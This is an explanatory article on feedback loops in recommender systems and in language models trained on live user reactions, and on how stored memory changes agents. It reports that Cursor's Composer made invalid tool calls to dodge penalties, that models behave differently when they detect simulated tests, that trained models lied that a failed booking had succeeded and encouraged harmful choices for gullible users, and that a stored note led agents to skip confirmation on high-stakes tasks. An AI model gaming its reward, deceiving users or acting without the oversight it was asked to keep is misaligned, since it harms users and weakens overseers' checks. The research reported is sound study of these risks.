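Suppose users' own interest would support giving football 10% of recommendations, but seeing football also leads people to click on it more, which adds half of its last share to its next one. Starting from 10%, football's share rises to 15%, then 17.5%, then 18.75%, and settles at 20%. In general, if interest supports a share of a and the extra clicks add back a fraction e of the last share, the share settles at a/(1 − e) when e is between 0 and 1. If a is still 10% but e is 0.8, football ends up with half of all recommendations.

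If e exceeds 1, each increase in the share produces a larger one. With e at 1.2, the share goes from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99% in five updates. The equation has no upper limit, although a real share can't exceed 100%. Perdomo and colleagues use the same equation, with a = 1, to show how retraining can diverge.

The first football example matters more for real recommenders because it doesn't look like a failure. The loop settles quickly and the model predicts clicks accurately, but football gets twice the share that users' own interest would support. Stability means only that the model fits the behaviour it has helped to produce. A stable model may not even have the lowest possible prediction error, since a different model might produce behaviour that is easier to predict. Neither stability nor the lowest possible error has much to do with whether users are better off.

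Retraining can also make predictions swing back and forth. A traffic app that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it and makes the prediction false. If the next version predicts congestion there, drivers avoid the road and that prediction becomes false too.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that "no-regret" learners reach a form of stability without some of the conditions that earlier theory required. These learners, which include many common online learning methods, have an average error that approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. However, as *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains, the guarantee applies to a version picked at random from all those the developer has deployed, and getting close to stability can take very many deployments. A system like Yandex's, with its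 thousand versions a week, could make that many, but its listeners use the latest version, and the guarantee doesn't apply to that version in particular.

The 2020 theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same user behaviour, whenever the developer deploys it. Reinstalling last year's recommender would then bring back last year's clicks. But real users remember what they have seen and keep their habits, which matters in the experiments on X described below.

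### What happens to simulated users

Theorems show when a feedback loop can run away, but not how it affects the range of content or the people watching. Researchers can study these two effects separately in simulations by holding one fixed while the other changes.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose preferences stayed fixed. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item new to them, based partly on preference and partly on the items' positions in a ranked list. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50 without changing. In the other, it started after ten steps and retrained at each of the next 90.

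They measured how similar people's choices became with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two users have both chosen by the number that either has chosen. For example, two people who have each watched ten videos, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is healthy because people with similar tastes often like the same things, so they used as a baseline an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

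When the recommender was trained only once, users' choices overlapped slightly too much for a while, then returned to the ideal level of overlap. With repeated training, the overlap rose above that level and kept rising, without a matching increase in how much users benefited. This happened with all four standard recommendation methods in the study, from simple popularity rankings to systems that infer tastes from past choices. Users who benefited less from the recommendations also tended to make choices more like their nearest neighbour's, so averages could hide a loss for people with minority tastes.

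These users ended up with narrower choices even though their tastes had not changed. Chaney and colleagues also point out that tests on old logs favour new recommenders that resemble the one in use when the logs were made.

Jiang and colleagues instead let tastes change. They use "filter bubble" to mean that a system shows a limited selection, and "echo chamber" to mean that repeated exposure increases or decreases a user's interest. Their simulated user saw 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps and was more likely to click on an item the more it interested them. Clicking on an item changed the user's interest in it by a small amount specific to that item, and ignoring it changed that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction.

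With four of the five recommenders tested, including both exploration methods described above, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that exposure reinforced most. The fifth recommender chose items at random, and interests still became more extreme, though slowly. Exploration therefore helps a system learn what people like but cannot by itself stop their tastes from changing.

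More accurate models sped up the drift. A recommender with an exact model of the user's interests caused faster drift than either exploration method because it immediately recommended items the user was likely to click on. Adding a little random noise to this recommender sped up the drift further, because the noise led it to recommend items with even stronger effects. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

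The best remedy was a growing supply of new items, which limits how often any single item can appear. When the number of items grew in proportion to time, interests stopped running away under both exploration methods but continued to under the recommenders with perfect knowledge.

The simulation, however, assumes a user who never gets bored, never forgets and is influenced by nothing outside the app. Jiang and colleagues prove that interests become extreme under "mild" mathematical conditions, but one of those conditions is that interest tends to keep growing once it is high. That may not hold for real people, who can tire of a favourite song if they play it too often. The simulation shows what would happen if interests were reinforced in this way, but only data from real people can show how common such reinforcement is.

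### What experiments on real platforms have found

Companies run many experiments on their recommenders, but they mostly measure engagement. In one experiment, Yandex tested three new versions of its ranking system, each on 5% of listeners, that differed only in how much weight they put on predicted likes. Compared with the existing system, likes did not change significantly with zero weight, rose 6.6% with some weight and rose 11.9% with double that weight. Total listening time rose by 2.1 to 2.5% in all three groups. Yandex could therefore change which behaviour its recommender encouraged with little effect on total listening time.

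In music, repetition isn't necessarily a fault either. The Yandex team notes that listeners often want to return to familiar tracks, while finding new favourites benefits them over a longer period. If we measured only variety, we would classify listeners who repeat tracks as trapped in a bubble, whether they were content or bored.

Outsiders can audit a recommender, often by creating automated accounts, giving each a scripted viewing history and recording what the site suggests. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) covers several studies of YouTube, with mixed results. In a laboratory experiment with 108 undergraduates, researchers manipulated search and viewing histories about the 2016 US presidential election and found that recommendations reinforced existing political beliefs. Another study found that YouTube's recommendations may stop reflecting a user's earlier preferences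 after enough new interactions, which breaks up the user's filter bubble. One large analysis covered 257,000 videos and 803,000 recommendations. Automated accounts have no opinions, so audits that use them can measure the mix of content in great detail but not whether it changes users' opinions.

To find out whether people's views change, researchers need to assign real users to different feeds at random. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

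Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, thought that switching the algorithm off might not reveal its full effect, because some of it could persist. In the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, the researchers ran an experiment without the company's involvement. They paid users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

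The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on the same one.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Chose policy priorities associated with Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
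| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the differences in the first column are statistically significant. The group that switched the algorithm off was about three times larger, so a small sample can't explain the lack of an effect there. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved opinion slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side.

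A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in some participants' feeds. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news organisations. It also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. This helps explain why the effect appeared in only one direction. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it still includes posts from accounts they followed because of the algorithm.

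This result may not apply to typical users who are new to the algorithm, because the people on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default.

Two other experiments changed the content of feeds more selectively. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports on 1,256 people on X. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down in their feeds. The experiment that reduced exposure had 727 people and the one that increased it had 529, each with a control group. The reranking changed how people felt about the opposing party, measured on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

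*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, X and Reddit, again through a browser extension. Four aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth added news. The experiment found significant effects on polarisation, the number of positive experiences people had and the time they spent on the platforms.

So a feed can influence how people feel about their opponents, even though switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not. The reranking studies targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings. X's algorithm changes many things at once, and the effects of those changes may be too weak or too varied to shift the same measure.

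### Why theory and experiments disagree

Simulations predict that tastes will run to extremes, while experiments find small changes or none. One reason for the difference is that the simulated world is closed. In most of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the simulated user chose from 100 items, whereas Instagram's recommender selects from hundreds of millions of videos and new ones arrive constantly. Jiang and colleagues found that a growing supply of items is the best protection against runaway interests. Real users also get bored, talk to friends and read news elsewhere, which weakens the link between one day's recommendations and the next day's clicks and so lowers e in the football equation.

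The experiments are also short. If a feedback loop changes people a little each month, a study of ten days or seven weeks may miss most of the effect. Changes in political identity are especially hard to measure in that time because people form their political identity over many years. An interest in a type of video could change much sooner, but the political experiments were not designed to measure that.

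A recommender can keep influencing users after it is removed. On X, people kept following accounts they had followed because of the algorithm. A company could therefore restore an old version of its weights exactly and still have users whose habits the newer version had changed. Perdomo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that behaviour depends only on the current model.

The most serious mismatch concerns the claim that the model itself drifts. The experiment on X compared its algorithm, as it stood in the summer of 2023, with a feed without one, so it can't show whether years of learning from clicks had moved the rankings in a conservative direction or engineers had built them that way. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the feed already favoured right-wing content in 2016, when the platform introduced ranking and had a different owner. A recent, deliberate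 change is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, but the earlier finding doesn't show whether learning or design was responsible.

A platform could test for drift directly by freezing a copy of its recommender and keeping a randomly chosen group of users on it for several months, while everyone else used the version that continues to learn. The company could compare the range of subjects each group saw and what each group chose when they searched on their own. The frozen copy would need a way to handle new videos and would gradually become less accurate. ByteDance ran a live test with a similar design, but the published results cover only a week and measure only how well each model predicted what users would do.

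## What happens when a language model keeps training on its users' reactions?

A language model writes its own output, while a recommender can only choose among videos, songs or posts that somebody else has made. The language model therefore has many more ways to get a good reaction, and training it on users' reactions can change what it tells people. The best-documented commercial case is Cursor, whose two models, Tab and Composer, both train on what programmers do with their output. The figures on both models come from the company itself.

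### The 25% threshold in Cursor Tab

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, so a good model should often show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter to decide which suggestions to show, according to an outside analysis that Jain cites. The filter used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, to score each suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%.

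Cursor built the decision into the reward signal instead. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then showing the suggestion earns on average:

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, while showing nothing always earns 0. Training that raises the average reward therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The same method works for any threshold c, with a reward of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection. Copilot's 15% threshold would need rewards of 0.85 and −0.15. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because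 it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A model could raise its acceptance rate just by withholding all but its safest suggestions, so the number of accepted suggestions matters too. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them (an invented rate), which is 300 accepted and 700 rejected. The new model would make 790 and users would accept 38.4%, which is 303 accepted and 487 rejected. Programmers would get about as much useful help as before and reject 30% fewer suggestions.

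However, the simplified reward measures only whether somebody accepted the suggestion. If a programmer accepts a plausible line containing a security flaw, the reward is 0.75, the same as for accepting a correct line.

### Why the method needs fresh data

Tab learns by a policy gradient method. The model makes somewhat random choices, and training makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low reward less likely. The rule for improving the average reward J is:

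∇J(θ) = average of R(s,a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the programmer's code, a for the model's suggestion and R for the reward. The model makes that suggestion with probability π(a | s, θ). The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the suggestion more likely, so a positive reward moves them that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

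The average has to reflect how often the current model would make each suggestion. Suppose that in some situation an older version offered suggestion X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, while the current version offers each half the time. Averaging over the old logs then gives the right direction for the older version, not the current one. Engineers can correct for this by counting each example of Y five times and each example of X about 0.56 times. But a few unusual reactions to Y would then have a large effect, and the correction can't account for suggestions that the older version never made.

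Cursor releases each new version of Tab quickly so that it can collect users' reactions to it, and the cycle takes only 1.5 to 2 hours. Release is therefore a step in the training process. This gives anyone designing a release gate an incentive to keep testing short, because every hour spent testing a version delays the fresh data needed for the next training step.

### Composer's two reward hacks

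Composer handles larger tasks than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues explain that users are much harder to simulate than computers. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate the user. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. The new version must then pass tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.

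In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for responses. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes another weakness of this kind of A/B test. People change what they ask for as they get used to a model. A model can therefore improve its score without getting better at any task, by leading users to send more of the requests it already handles well. For example, if programmers learned to give Composer only easy jobs, it would receive fewer dissatisfied messages. There is no evidence that this happened at Cursor, but the published figures couldn't rule it out.

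Composer also learned two behaviors that raised its reward but that Cursor didn't want. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid any negative reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1, failure earns −1 and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts at such tasks less likely. Broken calls avoid this penalty because they are discarded and have no effect on training, so they make up a growing share of what the model does. Tab can also avoid a negative reward by showing nothing, which earns zero, but Cursor wanted Tab to have and use that option. Cursor fixed the problem in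 Composer by keeping broken calls in the data and giving them a negative reward.

The second, subtler hack was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking a question let it avoid a penalty. Programmers want questions when an instruction is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many. If Cursor hadn't intervened, the rate of edits would have fallen sharply. Its engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. They don't explain how they discovered the broken tool calls.

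### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real programmers object when their work doesn't get done, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

This is partly true, since both hacks left programmers with work undone. But when the training data come from the version now in use, training can reinforce a hack only after that version has used it on real people. Cursor's tests evidently didn't stop these hacks from reaching users, although Jackson and colleagues don't say how many versions the tests have blocked.

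Cursor's engineers caught the problem with the clarifying questions by watching the rate of edits. The reward, which was based on users' reactions, didn't reveal this problem either. If it had captured users' irritation, training would have discouraged the questions. Cursor's argument that a higher reward means a better model depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in these two cases it didn't.

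Training on live users has drawbacks that simulation avoids. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, an infrastructure company that partners with Cursor, points out that a failed attempt in simulation only wastes some computing time, while a failed live attempt gives a real person a bad experience. Simulation also lets a model try the same task 16 or even 128 times and compare the results, but a user provides only one attempt. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, adds that live training can't create a model from scratch because people won't use a bad model long enough to provide feedback.

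Cassano also reports that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it. This supports Cursor's case for training on real sessions, but it also makes any test in an artificial environment less reliable, which could include the tests each new version has to pass.

Reward hacks that annoy people are the easiest kind to find. A developer has less chance of hearing about a trick that pleases them.

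### Hearts as a reward signal

Meta trained a chatbot on users' approval, using real data from its Meta AI assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by Love Reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more were more likely to be active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received one.

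The team trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate how likely a reply is to get a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. They compared the versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users |
|---|---|---|
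| Baseline | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% |

If the baseline received a heart on one message in a thousand, a 28% increase is about one extra heart per 3,600 messages. Along with that small increase, the replies became visibly more positive and "bubbly". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both trained versions, and helpfulness fell further in the aggressive one. Safety suffers partly because users seldom give hearts to refusals, even correct ones. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model also began to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart as they say goodbye, so a model can get more hearts by saying goodbye more often.

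Han and colleagues propose using the same reward model in a release gate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. But Meta hadn't trained those versions to maximise hearts, and once a model has trained against a score, a high score is much weaker evidence of quality and can't reveal behaviour that exploits the score. Han and colleagues recommend combining the reward model with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mostly measures positive tone.

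Meta trained its system in batches, with each run taking one or two days on 256 processors, and compared versions before choosing between them. Training a model to earn heart reactions is also fairly harmless. Researchers have studied more harmful ways of winning approval only in simulations.

### What models learn from users they can manipulate

In the best-known experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version, labelled the highest- and lowest-rated ones as good and bad, and trained the model on those labels.

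The researchers chose four situations in which they expected users' approval to conflict with users' interests. In one, a user asked for help booking a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or sometimes to talk them out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and the model learned to encourage them because they rated encouraging replies highly. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, including in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

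Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so the team divided users into two groups. "Gameable" users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour and the others wouldn't. The descriptions given to the model hinted at each user's character, for example that a person was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give harmful advice to them while behaving well with almost everyone else.

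A small share can have such a large effect because a model that can tell two groups apart doesn't have to compromise between them. If a share s of users is gameable, the average reward is:

average reward = s × (reward from gameable users) + (1 − s) × (reward from everyone else)

The model can get better feedback from gameable users without getting worse feedback from everyone else, so its best response to gameable users is the same whether they make up 50% of users or 2%. A smaller share only gives training fewer examples to learn from.

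Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. A developer might therefore conclude that the problem had gone away, which could make this remedy worse than none. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking example the model stopped lying and steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy example, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

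Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original. When 2% of users were gameable, the tests showed no difference at all. The test questions contained none of the hints that triggered the bad advice.

The experiment used simulated users in situations designed to reward bad behaviour, and some assumptions were implausible, as the team acknowledges. For example, in one set of conversations, users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience afterwards. The results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. Some people may also rate replies dishonestly, which a later section covers.

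### When the model can't tell users apart

In real chats, people rarely say that they are gullible or want flattery. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model isn't told what each user wants. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, in conversations with simulated users whose emotional reactions supplied the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0 to 50% and kept the rest of the training the same.

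Each trained model then responded to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34% of these posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault. This share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers in the training population. Models trained without validation-seekers stayed close to the original.

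The trained models could still distinguish the two groups of posters at least as well as before, but they had become more likely to take the poster's side, whoever the poster was. In the formula above, a model that can't tell which group a user belongs to has to treat everyone the same way, so the share s matters a great deal.

Asking for honesty made little difference. The rate at which the model excused at-fault posters rose by 11 points for those who asked to be told directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't. Training on the reactions of users who preferred to be excused also affected the answers given to users who wanted honesty.

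Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the model could see each user's goal during training. Its behavior was then much closer to what Williams and colleagues had found. It sided with at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It excused other at-fault posters less often than the original model did. Hiding information about users from a model therefore removes one problem but creates another. Standard tests for flattery and empathy again did not detect the change.

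The pattern may extend beyond the laboratory. Other developers had trained models for empathy and released them publicly. Of the six that were usable, five more often excused at-fault posters who had asked for honesty than the models they were based on did. Those models differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't identify the cause. The team had made predictions about two of the models in advance, and one of those two did not show a clear effect. We also don't know what share of real users want validation above all. The share in the original set of simulated users, 24.6%, reflects how its designers wrote their characters.

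### How common are live updates at the end of 2026?

Most language models still don't learn this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Even Cursor relies on fixed weights for some of its work. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that teams of Cursor's agents keep a shared "field guide" of surprising findings, because the models can't store these in their weights.

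The main laboratories train on what users do, but the programmes they have disclosed work in batches. Meta used heart reactions, and OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. SpaceXAI and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 together on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering many kinds of interaction between users, code and software tools. The next models have also come out as numbered releases. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes that version's improvements to a larger base model and a longer training run on harder tasks.

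None of these companies has described a general-purpose chatbot whose weights change while the public uses it. They publish little about their training, so such a system could exist.

Individuals can already use OpenClaw-RL, an open-source tool, to train an agent on their own conversations with it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool as a way to improve an agent simply by using it. After each action, a second model reads what happened next and casts several votes on whether the action was good, bad or neither, and the majority vote becomes the reward. For example, a user who repeats a request is probably dissatisfied, while "that worked" is a good sign.

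Some replies also explain what the agent should have done. If the owner writes "you should have checked the file first", the judging model turns this into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the agent's model would then have been to produce each word of its original answer. Training adjusts the weights to bring the model's probabilities without the hint closer to these, so that the agent tends to act as though it had the hint even when nobody provides one. A hint conveys much more than a single score, but only some replies contain a usable correction.

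In Wang and colleagues' design, the model answers the next request while a judge scores its last answer and a trainer adjusts its weights. New weights go live at fixed points so that the user always gets one consistent version. In simulations of users from different professions, the model adapted to each person's preferences after about ten sessions, faster than methods that store notes or skills. But the design includes no step that tests new weights before they go live, and ten sessions with one person provide little evidence about what else has changed in the model.

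*Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes shortening the interval further. A small network would generate part of a model's weights from the current conversation and revise them as the conversation continued. A developer could test this network, but not every set of weights it might produce.

Models have also begun to edit weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights changed some of its own and raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This did not involve users' reactions, and the researchers want a person to approve every model made this way. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A small edit can evidently have a large effect, so the size of an update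 is a poor guide to how much testing it needs.

### Should models learn on the job?

The main argument for training on users' reactions is that the most useful lessons appear only after release. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Dwarkesh Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who does endless classroom exercises but can never take an internship. Laboratories use an estimated 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users, but almost none of the experience gained from those interactions improves the model.

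Patel also thinks simulation has limits. A model can attempt the same programming task a thousand times in identical copies of a computer, but nobody can replay an election campaign or the founding of a company. The results may take years, and the circumstances never repeat exactly. To become good at such work, models need to learn from a small amount of messy experience, as people do.

Patel himself raises the objection that the weights may not have to change. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, and a model could perhaps hold six months of experience in its context window, the text it can read at once. He doubts this would be enough, because the stored text would keep growing with every user and because people compress their experience as they learn, which helps them generalise from it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer, is less worried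 and expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without a special method.

Catastrophic forgetting is a more technical obstacle. Researchers have tried to avoid it by letting only part of a system change. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a larger model. The module updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. A later Google method, Nested Learning, lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. In *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM's Gabe Goodhart thinks this could reduce forgetting but doesn't solve it.

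Goodhart also worries about reliability. "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust," he argues, since users expect what worked yesterday to work today. A model that keeps learning could behave differently with different people, which would make it harder to secure. Transformer adds that hostile users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and that even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates. Frequent updates are workable for a narrow product like Cursor, where programmers can often see whether the code runs. It is much harder to tell from a user's reaction whether advice about a marriage or an addiction was good.

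Researchers also disagree about how soon the technical problems will be solved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a serious limitation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that it may be easier to overcome than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Developers can already give an agent much of the practical benefit of continual learning through persistent memory.

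## How does stored memory change an agent whose weights stay fixed?

An agent with persistent memory can behave differently from one month to the next even though nobody has touched its weights. As with Grok's threads on X, the difference comes from the text that the model reads along with each request, which here includes stored notes:

reply = f(weights, request, notes)

The calculation f is still fixed, but the notes change over time and differ between users. The same request can therefore get a different reply later, or different replies for two people on the same day.

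### From a conversation to a note and back

Either a person or the agent first has to decide what to write down. In Claude Code, programmers can write standing instructions in a file, and the agent keeps its own notes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Developers who build other agents on Claude can use Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which gives the model a folder of files that it can create, read, edit and delete. While this tool was in beta, Anthropic automatically instructed the model to keep the folder up to date, coherent and organised. The instruction didn't include recording when a preference applied, an omission that matters in the experiments below.

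ChatGPT makes most decisions about what to store without a request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 people's accounts and found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that ChatGPT stored over 95% of entries without a request. Both studies detected requests by looking for words such as "remember", so they may have missed requests phrased differently.

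Some agents keep their notes in plain text files. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, OpenClaw, which runs on its user's own computer and reads and edits its files directly. Other agents use a searchable store, which holds many short entries and returns the ones closest in meaning to the current request. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes Spark, a commercial memory service that saves each lesson with a title and the question a future agent might ask when it needs that lesson. Spark ranks entries by relevance and by whether agents have found them useful before.

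In a later session, the notes have to get back into the model's context. Software can load a whole file at the start, which guarantees that every note is included but also brings in notes about other jobs. A search returns fewer notes, though it may return the wrong ones. Some systems search automatically, while in Spark the agent has to start the search itself.

Finally, the model reads the notes alongside the user's request. It treats them as ordinary text, and no fixed rule determines how much they should influence its response.

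### What an agent can gain from its notes

Tablan and colleagues tested whether notes can make up for weights that don't learn. They used 97 customer-service tasks from a banking benchmark in which the agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Another language model played the customer. The agent attempted each task four times, and an attempt succeeded only if it left the bank's database in exactly the right state.

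One version of the agent could search the documents but kept no notes. A second learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and a third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agents with memory then wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". They could save rules only after the conversation had ended and they knew whether they had succeeded, so they could not save a confident mistake halfway through.

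| Share of attempts that succeeded | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Notes based on success or failure alone | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Notes based on corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Notes written by the other model | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often with corrections as without memory. For Sonnet 5, the ratio was 1.6. Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on its first attempt, when its memory was empty, and 23 on its fourth. It did even better with notes from Sonnet 5, which had solved more of the tasks. An organisation could therefore switch models and keep much of what its agents had learned.

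The gains were not always stable. When Mistral Large solved a task using notes based on corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for notes based on success or failure alone.

All of these results come from the company that makes Spark, which tested its agents on the same 97 tasks repeatedly. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents were not just looking up stored answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the notes also helped a different model. But there was little sign that a lesson from one task helped with another. When an agent first attempted the later tasks, its memory already held rules from most of the earlier ones, yet it did no better on first attempts than the agent without memory. The team attributes this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule.

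Tablan and colleagues also point out that a rule general enough to help in new situations can be wrongly applied to a situation that only looks similar to those it was meant for. This caused little harm in their tests. Other researchers have designed tests specifically for this risk.

### The memory trap

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent learns a harmless lesson in one situation and applies it in another. They tested five Claude models in most experiments and GPT-5.6 in a smaller set.

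The researchers began with 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or cancelling an unused access token. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Pairing each chore with six versions of the reply produced 120 sessions per model. After one session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

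The researchers then opened a new session, loaded the note and gave the agent one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes. A model judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the new tasks at 9. In 200 of the tasks, the agent could discover a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. In every task, the researchers instructed the agent to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

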